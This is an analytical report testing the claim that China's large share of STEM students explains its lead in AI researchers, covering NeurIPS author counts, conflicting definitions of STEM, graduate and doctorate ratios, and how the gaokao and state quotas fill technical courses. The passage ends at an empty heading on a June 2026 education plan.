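# China's STEM education and its lead in AI researchers: how to judge the link

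## The claim, and the background needed to judge it

Most of the world's leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) work in either China or the United States. The United States had more of them for years, but by 2025 China had passed it on the usual measures, which count people who write AI papers. Some people attribute the change to better Chinese universities or tighter American visa rules. Another explanation is that China teaches science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) to a much larger share of its students than the United States does, and so has more people who can go on to AI research. The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* (2026), the audio version of an article of 25 March 2026, gives this explanation.

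### What The Economist published

Most of the article concerns people who already publish research. The Economist sampled 600 papers from the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a large annual AI conference, and looked up where their almost 4,000 authors had studied and where they now worked. For a wider count, it used data from Digital Science, a research-data company. By that count, China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, though fewer per head of population. Students make up 47% of China's researchers, compared with about 30% in the West.

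Directly after these figures, The Economist wrote that "around two-fifths of Chinese university students study STEM subjects", roughly double the American share. It conceded that not all of these graduates will innovate at the frontier, but argued that "scale matters" because a large pool of people who understand AI makes breakthroughs more likely and helps new technologies spread.

The supporting opinion comes from Daniel Hook, who runs Digital Science. He thinks China is creating a "high-quality, highly trained workforce who are AI-sensitive", and he expects a great many companies to come out of it. His point is more about companies and the spread of technology than about research. Engineers who are comfortable with AI might well start more companies without adding any authors to leading conferences, so Hook could be right even if the link between STEM enrolment and the number of researchers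 is weak.

The STEM figure appears between Digital Science's data and Hook's remark, so a reader could easily take it for another of the company's findings. The Economist does not say that it is, and names no other source. Digital Science's published work makes it doubtful that the figure is the company's. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, summarised a study by Hook that drew on Dimensions, the company's database of publications, grants, patents, clinical trials and policy documents. The key findings include 30,000 active AI researchers in China and a "massive student and postdoctoral population", but no figure for STEM enrolment. A database of that kind is well suited to counting authors but not undergraduates, so the two-fifths figure probably comes from education statistics, and its meaning depends on which ones.

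The wording has already changed in retelling. In *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, the London business paper City AM changed two-fifths to "around 40 per cent" and compared China with Western countries in general, including Britain, whereas The Economist compared it only with America. City AM also wrote that the shift in talent reflects the scale of China's education system and its ability to keep graduates, a firmer causal claim than the original. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think-tank, gives a similar ratio, with Chinese students roughly twice as likely as American ones to major in STEM. Agreement between outlets is weak evidence until someone traces each version back to a count.

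The argument about scale also depends on the number of STEM students, while the two-fifths figure is only a share. A country's number of STEM students is its number of young people, multiplied by the proportion who enter higher education and the proportion of those who choose STEM. The Lowy Institute says China has four times America's population and about the same rate of college attendance. On those round numbers, China would have four times as many STEM students if both countries had the same STEM share, and eight times as many if China's share were double America's. Population is therefore a larger factor than students' choice of subject.

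### Degrees, entrance examinations and universities in China

Chinese school-leavers compete for university places through the gaokao, the national entrance examination. About 13.35 million people took it in 2025, according to Global Times. Their scores largely decide which universities and subjects are open to them. Each university follows a state-approved enrolment plan that sets the number of places by subject and province.

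Successful candidates go on to one of two kinds of course. A bachelor's degree (benke) takes four years, or five in some subjects, and is comparable to an American bachelor's degree. A short-cycle diploma (zhuanke) takes two or three years at a vocational college and is closest to an American two-year associate degree. Since 2019, the education ministry has also let some vocational institutions teach bachelor's courses.

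Many published totals combine undergraduate and junior-college students. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on China's national statistics for 2025, gave a single figure of 10.708 million for undergraduate and junior-college enrolments and a separate figure of 1.438 million for graduate students. The most quoted measure of Chinese higher education, the gross enrolment rate, also combines the two groups. It reached 61.3% in 2025, according to the official statistical bulletin on education, *2025年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026). A gross rate divides all students, whatever their age or course, by the size of the age group that would normally attend, so a diploma student raises it as much as a bachelor's student. According to an older British Council comparison, China's entry rate passed 50% in 2019, about level with Britain's, but the proportion of young people starting a full bachelor's degree was still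 far higher in Britain.

Universities also differ greatly in money and standing. The Double First-Class programme, which replaced Projects 211 and 985, gives selected universities and departments extra funding. Its most famous members are Tsinghua University and Peking University, both in Beijing. Top universities are adding few places relative to the size of the whole system. China's education minister said in March 2026 that top-class universities had added 38,000 places in two years, China Services Info reported. That is about a third of one per cent of the undergraduate and junior-college intake in 2025 alone. The state's education plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to add more than 100,000 undergraduate places in the Double First-Class group, according to *学科动态* (2026), a bulletin from a Beijing university's planning office (发展规划处、学科建设办公室). That would still be only roughly one per cent of a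 year's intake. The national number of STEM students can therefore grow a great deal while the universities that train most researchers hardly change in size.

### NeurIPS as a sample of top researchers

Nobody keeps an official register of AI researchers, so the talent studies look at people who publish papers at NeurIPS instead. The conference dates from 1987 and presents refereed papers, meaning that other researchers assess each submission before the organisers accept or reject it. It has grown from an attendance of 1,354 in 2010 to about 26,000 registrations in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025).

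In 2025 the NeurIPS main track received 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%. The programme chairs wrote in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) that submissions had more than doubled since 2020 and that this had made reviewing noisier. They had to recruit more first-time area chairs, who oversee reviewers and recommend decisions, and experienced reviewers were scarce in some fast-growing topics. They still thought the accepted papers were consistent with the standard of earlier years. This noise matters less for a comparison between countries than for an individual author, provided the errors do not favour one country. The growth may matter more, because an author in 2025 belongs to a much larger group than an author in 2019 did, which makes "top researcher" a looser label.

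Damien Ma and Binyi Yang defend the choice of conference in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. Their study continues a series that MacroPolo, a think-tank that has since closed, began with the 2019 conference, and they value NeurIPS chiefly because the same source in every edition allows comparison over time. They also regard its authors as the people most likely to push the technology forward. (They count 5,823 accepted papers in 2025, more than the main track's 5,290, presumably because they include the conference's smaller tracks.)

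The Economist was more cautious about its own sample. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to be promoted, and China's habit of releasing models openly may encourage its researchers to publish. Much of America's best talent, meanwhile, now works in secretive company laboratories. These effects would inflate China's share of authors relative to its share of able researchers. Without estimates of their size, they are a reason to treat a narrow Chinese lead with care and a weaker reason to doubt a wide one.

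### Researchers, models and policy

A lead in AI researchers differs from a lead in AI models, the trained systems that companies release. In the summer of 2026, two charts on AI talent spread widely on the Chinese internet, and many people concluded from them that Chinese AI had overtaken American AI altogether. Xi Chunying accepted the trend in the data but rejected that conclusion in a commentary for a Chinese business site, 虎嗅网's *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* ("Has Chinese AI really overtaken America's?", 2026). One chart counted only the workplaces of first authors at NeurIPS, and a country's strength in AI also depends on chips, capital and the ability to turn research into products. In March 2026 the best American model still led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on a public ranking, as Fortune (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index.

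Governments still care about the number of researchers, partly because they have some control over it. The Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report* (2026) warns that America's advantages over China in developing, attracting and retaining STEM talent are narrowing rapidly. Meanwhile, American immigration policy has become stricter. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars some Chinese graduate students from entering the country. Ma called for its repeal in a Washington Post article in November 2026, which the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 summarised in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since the 2010s, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Economist also lists research funding cuts among the things that have unsettled applicants.

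By contrast, over two years China introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants to foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), though the headline suggests these measures have had limited success so far. China's January 2025 education strategy includes doctoral programmes with global influence and the early identification of promising pupils, according to the Australian Department of Education's summary.

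Which of these policies matters most depends on what produced China's lead. If the cause is the number of students in STEM courses, the United States would have to change what its young people study, and the results would take a decade or more to show among researchers. If the main cause is that Chinese graduates now stay in China, changes to visas and research funding could have an effect within a few years. A policy based on the wrong cause would be expensive, and the mistake would take a long time to notice.

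### From STEM student to researcher: six links

The STEM share can explain China's lead in researchers only if six things are true, which a reader can test in the order a student would meet them. If any of them is false, something other than the STEM share produced much of the lead.

1. STEM students. China's share has to be about double America's under one definition. The link breaks if the two figures cover different subjects, since statistical offices disagree about whether health, agriculture and social science belong to STEM, or if one is a share of students and the other a share of graduates.

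2. Comparable degrees. The Chinese students in the count have to be on courses that can lead to research. If a large part of them are taking short-cycle diplomas, the comparison with American bachelor's students fails. There is already a sign of trouble here. According to 凤凰网, China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020 and the United States about 500,000. That is a ratio of 3.4, a long way short of the eightfold gap that the round numbers above would give. College attendance in China was lower when those graduates enrolled, which accounts for some of the shortfall, and diplomas may account for much of the rest.

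3. Selection and training. The additional students have to include people with the ability to do research, and their courses have to teach them something. This fails if the ablest Chinese students would have chosen STEM anyway, because a larger share would then bring in mostly weaker candidates. It also fails if students learn little once they have arrived.

4. Research universities. Enough of these graduates have to reach institutions with strong laboratories and doctoral programmes. Here the danger is that enrolment grows mainly in colleges that send almost nobody on to research. Ellis reports that 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024, which suggests a fairly broad base, though still a small part of a system with some 3,000 universities and colleges.

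5. Published AI researchers. The graduates have to go into AI, as opposed to civil engineering or chemistry, and publish. The link is weak if most of them go elsewhere. It is also weak if China's count of authors is high mainly because its academics have stronger reasons to publish than American researchers of equal ability.

6. Researchers who work in China. A graduate who moves to California adds to the American total. In 2019 only about a third of the NeurIPS authors with a Chinese undergraduate degree had stayed in China, by The Economist's figures, and by 2025 the proportion was 68%. A change of that size would have raised China's number of researchers considerably even if the share of its students in STEM had never moved.

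## Counting STEM students: what the 40 per cent includes

Readers can check The Economist's two-fifths figure against official counts once they decide whether to count students or graduates, which subjects belong to STEM, which degrees to include, and which year to use. Compilers have made these choices differently, often without saying so. These differences are the main reason published figures for China's STEM graduates range from about two to more than eight times America's.

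### Students or graduates

The closest published match for The Economist's figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which compared graduates in several countries in 2020. China had 3.57 million STEM graduates, over 40% of its total, while the United States had about 820,000, or 20%. Russia, Germany, Iran and India all had shares above 30%, and France and Mexico also had higher shares than the United States. The American share is therefore low by international standards, and comparing China with Germany would have shown a much smaller gap.

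These are shares of graduates, although CSET says that China has the highest "percentage of students in STEM fields" and then, in the same sentence, supports this with a share of college graduates. The Economist's wording could have come from the first half of that sentence, but this is a guess.

China's 40% is the STEM share of everyone who graduated from a regular course in 2020, from two-year diplomas to doctorates. China's Ministry of Education (2021), in *2020-2021学年初全国各级各类学历教育学生情况*, a table of students by type and level, recorded 4.21 million bachelor's graduates, 3.77 million short-cycle graduates and 0.73 million postgraduates that year. The total is about 8.7 million, and the 3.57 million STEM graduates are 41% of it.

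The same table lists another 5.2 million people who graduated from adult and online courses. CSET must have left them out, because the 3.57 million STEM graduates would be only 26% of a total that included them. Some of these people studied STEM too, so 26% is too low, but the share depends heavily on which graduates are counted in the total. Enrolment figures have the same problem. Caixin Global's *Charts of the Day* (2025) put enrolment in Chinese higher education at 48.46 million in 2024, which is too many to be regular students alone. Two-fifths of that would be more than 19 million STEM students, a number that nothing in the graduate data supports.

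The Economist's loose wording matters little for regular courses in China, because counting students instead of graduates gives a similar share. Wu Yan, then deputy education minister, said in 2023 that more than 6.7 million undergraduates were majoring in engineering, according to China Daily's *China has world's largest engineering education system*. Statista, a data company that republishes the ministry's numbers, gives 19.9 million bachelor's students for 2022, so about 34% of them were in engineering. Science has roughly a fifth as many graduates as engineering, and at the same ratio, science students would bring the total to about 40%.

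Enrolment figures could mislead for the United States, because American students often change subject or leave before they finish. *STEM Talent* (2026), from the National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation, includes a study that followed pupils from secondary school. Of those who later declared a STEM major, 71% of the strongest fifth in mathematics completed a STEM degree, compared with 34% of the weakest fifth. The STEM share of American enrolments could therefore be well above the STEM share of graduates, so it is safer to compare graduates in both countries.

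### Which subjects count

CSET used the UNESCO and OECD definition of STEM, which covers computing and communications technology, engineering, manufacturing, construction, the natural sciences, mathematics and statistics. It excludes health, agriculture and the social sciences. The National Science Board instead uses the category "science and engineering", which includes psychology and the social sciences. This matters a great deal for the United States, where the social sciences account for more bachelor's degrees than any other field in the category.

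Two comparisons of bachelor's degrees in 2020 show how large the effect is. 凤凰网 gave figures of 1.7 million for China and 500,000 for the United States, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. *America's Innovation Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth*, from ITIF, a Washington think-tank on technology policy, gave nearly 2 million and just under 900,000, or 2.2 to 1. The most likely reason for the difference is that ITIF used data from the National Science Foundation, whose category includes the social sciences. The wider definition adds about 80% to the American count and less than 20% to the Chinese one.

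The choice of definition affects the shares even more. American institutions award about two million bachelor's degrees a year, and China awarded 4.2 million in 2020. On the narrow definition, STEM accounts for about 40% of Chinese bachelor's degrees and 25% of American ones. On the wide definition, which includes the social sciences, the shares are about 47% and 44%, so the claim that China has double the American share no longer holds.

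The narrow definition is better for a question about AI researchers, since few people come to machine learning from sociology. It is still a very rough proxy, because it counts a graduate in textile engineering or building construction the same as a graduate in mathematics.

Health subjects complicate the count because American sources classify them differently depending on the level of the degree. According to NCSES, the statistical agency inside the National Science Foundation, the national survey of doctorates includes health degrees in science and engineering, while the sources for other degrees put them in a separate group called "S&E-related". The numbers are large enough to affect the count. American institutions awarded 280,661 bachelor's degrees in the health professions in 2023, and in China 509,592 people finished short-cycle courses in medicine and health in 2020.

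Computing is the easiest subject to miscount because China's engineering category includes computer science and software engineering, according to Statista's *Number of undergraduate engineering graduates from Chinese higher education institutions*, while American tables list computing separately. Comparing the two countries' engineering totals therefore includes computing graduates in China but leaves them out in the United States. This omission has grown, as American bachelor's degrees in computing rose from about 52,000 in 2013 to about 114,000 in 2023.

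A single source can also mislabel its own figures. Statista's *Percentage of enrolled undergraduate engineering students at Chinese higher education institutions* gives engineering 40.45% of undergraduates in 2014, but the same page lists 5.12 million engineering students out of 15.41 million, which is 33%. The American Society of Women Engineers (SWE) also gives about 33% for engineering's share of Chinese first degrees that year. The higher percentage probably covers science and engineering together. When a source gives both a share and the counts behind it, checking the share against the counts catches this sort of mistake.

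### Which degrees count

About two-fifths of China's STEM graduates hold short-cycle diplomas. *2020-2021学年初全国普通专科分专业大类学生数*, a table of short-cycle students by subject from China's Ministry of Education (2021), records 467,480 graduates in electronic information in 2020, 422,146 in equipment manufacturing and 274,108 in civil engineering and architecture. Adding the smaller groups (energy and materials, water, chemicals, textiles, food processing, and resources and safety) brings the total to 1.37 million. Including transport, which mixes engineering with services such as running trains and airports, brings it to 1.61 million.

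CSET did not publish this breakdown, but the figures are consistent with its total of 3.57 million STEM graduates. If 1.7 million earned bachelor's degrees and between 1.37 and 1.61 million earned diplomas, the remaining 260,000 to 500,000 would have earned master's degrees or doctorates. That is plausible, since 729,000 postgraduates finished in all subjects. On these figures, diploma holders would make up between 38% and 45% of China's STEM graduates.

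CSET was fair to include them, since its American total also contains two-year associate degrees, but the American equivalent is much smaller. Of the 820,000 American STEM degrees, 500,000 are bachelor's degrees, which leaves at most 320,000 for associate degrees, master's degrees and doctorates combined. A comparison at all levels therefore counts well over a million Chinese technicians and at most a few hundred thousand American ones. Technicians can help an economy adopt AI, but very few of them will write conference papers.

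Leaving short-cycle diplomas out of both countries' counts reduces China's advantage from 4.4 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. China's STEM share hardly changes, because technical subjects account for 36% to 43% of short-cycle graduates, depending on whether transport is included, and about 40% of bachelor's graduates. The American share rises from 20% to about 25%, because STEM is less common among American degrees at other levels. The Economist's figure of two-fifths therefore holds even for degrees that can lead to research, but China's share is about 1.6 times the American share rather than "roughly double".

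### Which year

IndustryWeek's *The Countries With The Most STEM Graduates* reports that 40% of Chinese graduates in 2013 had completed a STEM degree, more than twice the American share. CSET's figure for China in 2020 is almost identical.

Separate counts of engineers support this. Engineering took about 33% of Chinese first degrees in 2014, and HolonIQ's *China's 2021 Bachelor's Graduates by Field of Study* (2022) gives one in three for 2021. The share in diploma courses changed slightly more. In data from the National Bureau of Statistics (*Number of Students in Undergraduate and Junior Colleges by Field of Study*), manufacturing, electronic information and civil construction accounted for about 34% of diploma graduates in 2011. The nearest equivalent groups accounted for 31% in 2020, though the ministry redrew some categories in between. This steadiness is not surprising, because the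 state approves the number of places in each subject.

The number of graduates has grown. In 2022 about 1.57 million Chinese students completed bachelor's degrees in engineering, and another 298,700 completed them in science, according to Statista's *Number of undergraduate science graduates from Chinese higher education institutions* (2023). The total of 1.87 million was about a tenth more than the 1.7 million in 2020. Growth has been faster across all levels. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech and what the US is overlooking* cites a projection of 12.22 million graduates in 2025, compared with 8.70 million in 2020.

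The Brookings article uses the 12.22 million to illustrate the supply of STEM talent, but that number covers graduates in every subject. If the STEM share has held steady at 41%, about 5 million of them are STEM graduates. If American output has also stayed near its 2020 level, the ratio of Chinese to American STEM graduates at all degree levels is now about 6 to 1. A proper count for 2025 could well change this estimate, but CSET's 4.4 to 1, still the best documented comparison, is probably too low for today.

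### How much is share and how much is size

With the choices fixed, the gap splits into two parts, the STEM share and the total number of graduates. Since 3.57 million is 40% of 8.9 million, and 820,000 is 20% of 4.1 million, the calculation for 2020 is:

STEM ratio = ratio of shares × ratio of all graduates

4.4 ≈ (40% ÷ 20%) × (8.9 million ÷ 4.1 million) ≈ 2 × 2.2

The 8.9 million is calculated from the rounded share, but the ministry's total of 8.70 million gives nearly the same answer. If only 20% of Chinese graduates had taken STEM degrees, China would have produced about 1.8 million STEM graduates, still more than twice the American number. Students' choice of subject and the total number of graduates therefore contributed about equally to the gap.

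At bachelor's level, the total number of graduates matters more than the STEM share. China's STEM share is about 1.6 times America's, and it has about 2.1 times as many bachelor's graduates. Multiplying the two gives the 3.4 to 1 ratio. By 2025 the imbalance had probably grown at all levels too, because China's total had risen to roughly three times America's while its STEM share apparently had not changed.

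The number of graduates depends on population and on graduates per head. China had 1.41 billion people in 2020, 4.3 times as many as the United States, which had 331 million. But China produced only about 6 graduates per thousand people, against about 12 in the United States. The gap is partly due to lower entry to Chinese higher education when those graduates enrolled. It is also partly due to how graduates are counted, since an American who takes an associate degree, a bachelor's degree and a master's degree is counted three times over the years.

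In 2020 China and the United States each had about 2.5 STEM graduates per thousand people. China's higher STEM share only made up for its lower output of graduates. For bachelor's degrees alone the United States was ahead, with about 1.5 per thousand to China's 1.2. On the estimate for 2025, China would have reached about 3.6 per thousand at all levels, clearly ahead of the United States if the American figure had not changed. Absolute numbers matter more for total research capacity, but a claim that China educates its young people more scientifically than America does has to rest on the figures per head, and those for 2020 do not support it.

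### Where "eight to one" comes from

Semafor's *Chinese universities rise in global rankings* (2026) gives the highest ratio of Chinese to American STEM graduates in circulation, "more than eight to one", without naming a source. The ratio is hard to reproduce, and the at least two ways to calculate it both have problems.

The Lowy Institute compared the two countries by multiplying population, college attendance and STEM share. The error is in the attendance term. Attendance rates may now be similar, but the numbers of people who graduated in 2020 differed by a factor of 2.2, about half the ratio of the two populations.

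The other is an older World Economic Forum count, which IndustryWeek reported, of 4.7 million recent STEM graduates in China and 568,000 in the United States in 2016, a ratio of 8.3 to 1. When CSET set out to update the Forum's figures, it found over a million fewer Chinese STEM graduates four years later and about 250,000 more American ones. Chinese universities were expanding throughout, so real changes of that size in opposite directions are very unlikely.

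A rough check suggests that the Chinese and American figures may not cover the same kinds of degrees. If 4.7 million STEM graduates were 40% of China's total, the country would have had nearly 12 million graduates, far more than the 8.70 million regular graduates of 2020 or the smaller class of 2016. The Chinese count could reach that level if it included adult and online courses. If 568,000 STEM graduates were 20% of the American total, there would have been 2.8 million graduates, well below the 4.1 million at all levels, so some American degrees are probably missing. The 8.3 ratio is not reliable enough to use without a better account of what each figure includes.

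| Ratio | China | United States | What the numbers cover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 to 1 | 4.7 million | 568,000 | "Recent" STEM graduates, 2016; degree levels unclear | IndustryWeek |
| 4.4 to 1 | 3.57 million | 820,000 | Diplomas to doctorates, narrow definition, 2020 | CSET |
| 3.4 to 1 | 1.7 million | 500,000 | Bachelor's degrees, narrow definition, 2020 | 凤凰网 |
| 2.2 to 1 | nearly 2 million | just under 900,000 | Bachelor's degrees, with social sciences, 2020 | ITIF |
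| 1.5 to 1 | 50,970 | 33,820 | STEM doctorates, 2022 | ITIF |

The rows for doctorates and for bachelor's degrees under the narrow definition are the most useful for judging the supply of AI researchers, because they cover people on a path to research.

### The miscount of Chinese engineers

The same mistakes produced almost the same ratio twenty years ago. In 2005 American newspapers, business leaders and politicians repeated the claim that China had graduated 600,000 engineers the year before, India 350,000 and the United States 70,000. That put China ahead of the United States by 8.6 to 1, and many people took it as proof that American engineering was about to lose its lead.

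Gary Gereffi, Vivek Wadhwa and colleagues at Duke University tried to trace the figures, and later published the work as *Getting the Numbers Right* (2008). They found that the Chinese total included graduates of two-year and three-year courses. Provinces reported to the ministry without a common definition of an engineer, so some of those counted may have been closer to technicians or motor mechanics. The American figure covered only bachelor's degrees and left out computing, which the Chinese figure included.

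The Duke team then counted engineering, computer science and information technology together in each country. For bachelor's degrees in 2004, it found about 352,000 in China and 137,000 in the United States, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. With shorter degrees included, the totals were about 644,000 and 222,000, or 2.9 to 1. China did have a lead, but the ratio was about a third of what people had been told. Most of the correction came from the American bachelor's count, which almost doubled once it included computing, so checking only the Chinese statistics would have missed much of the error.

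### Doctorates

The gap is narrower for doctorates, which are much closer to research than first degrees. According to ITIF, China awarded 50,970 STEM doctorates in 2022 and the United States 33,820. In 2000 the United States led by 17,830 to 7,520, and China overtook it in 2007. The United States still produced nearly three times as many per head of population in 2022.

The choice of subjects can reverse the order. Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues (2021), in *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth*, counted the doctorates of 2019 in three ways:

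| Doctorates in 2019 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| STEM with health sciences | 49,498 | 33,759 |
| STEM without health sciences | 39,830 | 30,609 |
| Science and engineering, with social sciences | 41,890 | 43,398 |

The United States was still ahead in 2019 on the widest definition, but China has since overtaken it. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) gives 53,000 for China in 2022 and 45,000 for the United States in 2023.

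Zwetsloot and colleagues also projected that China would award 77,179 STEM doctorates in 2025, nearly twice the American number. The number of STEM doctorates awarded in China had been about 93 per cent of the number of entrants six years earlier, so they applied that rate to the 83,134 entrants of 2019. The latest internationally comparable data are for 2022, so we can test the projection three years before its end point.

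ITIF's figure of 50,970 Chinese doctorates in 2022 is best compared with the projection that excludes medicine, which was 43,140. ITIF's series matches that version, since both have about 7,520 doctorates in 2000 and about 24,430 in 2007. China exceeded that projection by 18%. Comparing ITIF's figure with the projection that includes medicine, 55,396, would wrongly suggest a shortfall. The American projection without health sciences was 33,020, very close to the outcome.

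China awarded 82,000 doctorates in all subjects in 2022, according to Statista's *Number of graduates from master's and doctor's degree programs at public universities* (2023). If 79% were in STEM or medicine, as in 2019, that would be about 65,000, which is also well above the projected 55,396. On both measures China was more than a year ahead of the projection, so it probably passed 77,000 before 2025. Zwetsloot and colleagues had warned that their estimates might be low, because most Chinese doctoral students reportedly finish in three to five years. When intake is growing, faster completion means that larger classes graduate sooner.

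Whether China's lead in STEM doctorates comes from a higher STEM share or from more doctorates overall depends on which degrees and fields are counted. In 2019 the United States awarded more doctorates than China across all subjects, 73,052 against 62,578. By Zwetsloot and colleagues' count, 79% of the Chinese doctorates were in STEM, against 46% of the American ones, so the higher share accounted for China's whole lead. The National Science Board's figures suggest instead that the United States has the higher share. They put 79% of American research doctorates in science and engineering in 2023, while the Board's count of 53,000 for China would be about 65% of that country's 82,000 doctorates. The Board includes health and the social sciences for the United States but leaves out medicine for China, because the Chinese data do not separate clinical degrees from research degrees. It also uses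 a narrower set of American doctorates.

Doctoral counts are also based on where the university is, which affects the American figure far more than the Chinese one. International students received about 42% of American STEM doctorates between 2010 and 2019, while they made up about 7% of doctoral students in China in 2018. American citizens and permanent residents earned 19,682 STEM doctorates in 2019, so China's lead of about 1.5 to 1 that year becomes 2.5 to 1 if the American count leaves out foreign students. In computing, the field closest to AI, people on temporary visas earned 61% of American doctorates in 2024.

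## How schools, exams and state quotas fill STEM courses

Schools help keep China's STEM share steady by teaching every pupil enough mathematics to make a technical degree possible. The state also keeps it steady by approving the number of places in each subject before anyone applies. If the share depended on teenagers' interests, it would probably have varied more.

### Mathematics and AI lessons

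Chinese pupils cannot drop mathematics. The education ministry's 2022 curriculum allots it 13% to 15% of lesson time in the nine years of compulsory schooling, or roughly 140 to 160 lessons a year, and science another 8% to 10%. Mathematics then accounts for 150 of the 750 marks in the gaokao, whatever subject a pupil plans to study, so those who neglect it will struggle to enter a good university. Most American states require three or four years of high-school mathematics, but pupils have more say over how advanced their courses are, and many universities do not require a test score.

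Wang Yang, a mathematician and vice-president of the University of Hong Kong, thinks China's long emphasis on mathematics, physics and languages gives it an advantage in the age of AI, according to Xinhua's *Experts call for new approach to cultivate AI-ready talent* (2026). He added that students would need stronger critical thinking and judgment to use that advantage.

AI lessons are much newer and take up far less time. The ministry planned to spread general AI education faster at every stage of schooling in 2026 (邓, *2026,这些教育工作关乎你我*, 2026). In April, it and four other departments issued an action plan on AI in education (gmt8press, *Five departments*, 2026). Schools in Beijing have had to teach at least eight hours of AI a year since autumn 2025. Even the oldest of those pupils will not finish a bachelor's degree before about 2030, so these lessons cannot have contributed to China's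 current lead in researchers.

### Choosing gaokao subjects

Pupils in Hubei, a province in central China, choose their subjects for the gaokao, the college entrance exam, at about sixteen. Everyone takes Chinese, mathematics and a foreign language. As in most provinces, they must add either physics or history, and then two subjects from chemistry, biology, politics and geography. The exam lasts two to four days depending on the subjects, according to Xinhua's *12.9 mln Chinese take 2026 college entrance exam to chase dreams* (2026).

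Lin's choice at sixteen limits which degrees she can apply for. Since 2024 most science and engineering degrees have required both physics and chemistry, so a pupil who takes history gives up almost all of engineering. A pupil who takes physics and chemistry can still apply for economics, law and many of the humanities. That makes them the cautious choice for an undecided pupil, and Lin takes them.

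The ministry introduced these rules after a trial of a reformed exam system led many pupils to avoid physics. Shanghai and Zhejiang, which held the first exams under that system in 2017, let pupils choose their three extra subjects much more freely. Marks in those subjects depended on a candidate's rank among everyone who took the paper, so many pupils avoided competing with the strongest, who tended to take physics. The requirement to choose between physics and history, and later the chemistry requirement, brought pupils back.

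Most of the Chinese researchers who now publish at NeurIPS finished school before pupils faced Lin's choice. An author aged 27 in 2025 would typically have taken the gaokao in about 2016, when schools still divided pupils into an arts stream and a science stream. That system also made pupils commit to one side early. The newer rules are therefore better evidence of how China maintains its STEM share than of how it produced today's researchers.

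### How the state sets places and courses

While Lin is revising, universities and officials settle how many places she will compete for. Each university proposes its intake by subject and province, within limits officials set. If twice as many people want to study computing that year, the score needed for a place goes up but the number of places stays the same. Applicants' preferences therefore affect who studies computing, but they change the number of students only if officials adjust the intake plan.

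A subject must also be in the education ministry's catalogue before a university can admit students to it. The 2025 undergraduate catalogue is the basis for admissions, degrees, education statistics and forecasts of demand for graduates. It marks some subjects as state-controlled because they concern national security or special industries. Under a notice from the ministry (教育部, 2025), a university that wants to offer an ordinary subject files an application, which goes through public notice and review. State-controlled subjects and those new to the catalogue need approval after an expert assessment.

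Universities thus make most of the proposals, and not all are technical. Beijing Jiaotong University's new courses in that notice include smart manufacturing and intelligent vehicles, but also sports training and international journalism.

The ministry has revised the catalogue every year since 2024. In 2026 it added 38 subjects, bringing the total to 883, and universities could admit students to them the same year, according to 陈红平 (2026), in *大学专业调整不是简单的“加减法”* ("Adjusting university subjects is not simple addition and subtraction"). One of the new subjects is embodied intelligence, which concerns AI in robots and other physical machines. Xinhua's *China adds new university majors to support national strategic needs* (2026) reports that Sichuan University received approval for the country's first degree in semiconductor processes and equipment, and also mentions new programmes in tai chi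 and art therapy.

Between 2021 and 2025 universities opened 10,200 undergraduate courses and closed or suspended 12,200. 陈红平 puts the combined change at over 30% of all courses, which implies that there were no more than about 75,000 courses nationally and that at least 16% of them closed or stopped admitting students. Yang (2026) reports in *China's universities cut 12,000 'obsolete' degrees amid race to embrace AI era* that technology gained at the expense of arts and languages. A language course that closes may have had twenty students while a new engineering course has two hundred, so only the enrolment plans show how many students have moved.

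### From a ranked list to an engineering course

Many Chinese parents treat a degree mainly as a route to a secure and well-paid job, and advisers are paid to tell them which subjects lead to one. In 2023 the best known adviser, Zhang Xuefeng, set off a national argument by telling a parent that a subject chosen blindfolded would be better than journalism. AI skills now earn a large premium, and some parents want their children to start learning them early, according to CNA's *China’s AI talent race is starting younger* (2026). A Beijing parent told Xinhua that the new degree subjects would be highly sought-after. These accounts are consistent with the incentives families face, but they don't measure how families choose.

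After the exam, Lin learns her score and her rank among Hubei's physics candidates. Suppose she comes 20,000th. She can list up to 45 groups of courses, each belonging to one university, and name up to six courses in each group. She puts computing first wherever she can.

A computer then processes the candidates in order of rank. When it reaches Lin, it goes down her list to the first group with a free place. Her first twelve groups are full, so it sends her file to the thirteenth, at a provincial engineering university, and her remaining 32 choices no longer matter. Candidates with higher scores have filled all six courses she named in that group, but Lin had ticked a box agreeing to reassignment, so the university gives her a place in materials engineering. If she had left the box empty, the university could have returned her file, and she would have had to choose from the places left in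 a later round.

For the planners this is a success, because the materials course is full. Lin counts as a STEM student just as much as someone who had wanted to study materials since childhood. Zhejiang and Shandong, however, let applicants rank individual courses, up to 80 in Zhejiang and 96 in Shandong, so nobody has to accept a course they didn't list.

American students usually choose a major in their first year or two of university, although some engineering schools and crowded computing departments select students earlier. Among those who began college in 2011–12 and declared a major, about 30% changed it within three years, compared with 35% of those who started in STEM, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. Chinese students can also apply to change subject, but universities commonly limit how many may do so or require good marks. China therefore keeps more of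 the students who start in STEM than the United States does, including some who would rather study something else.

### The education plan of June 2026

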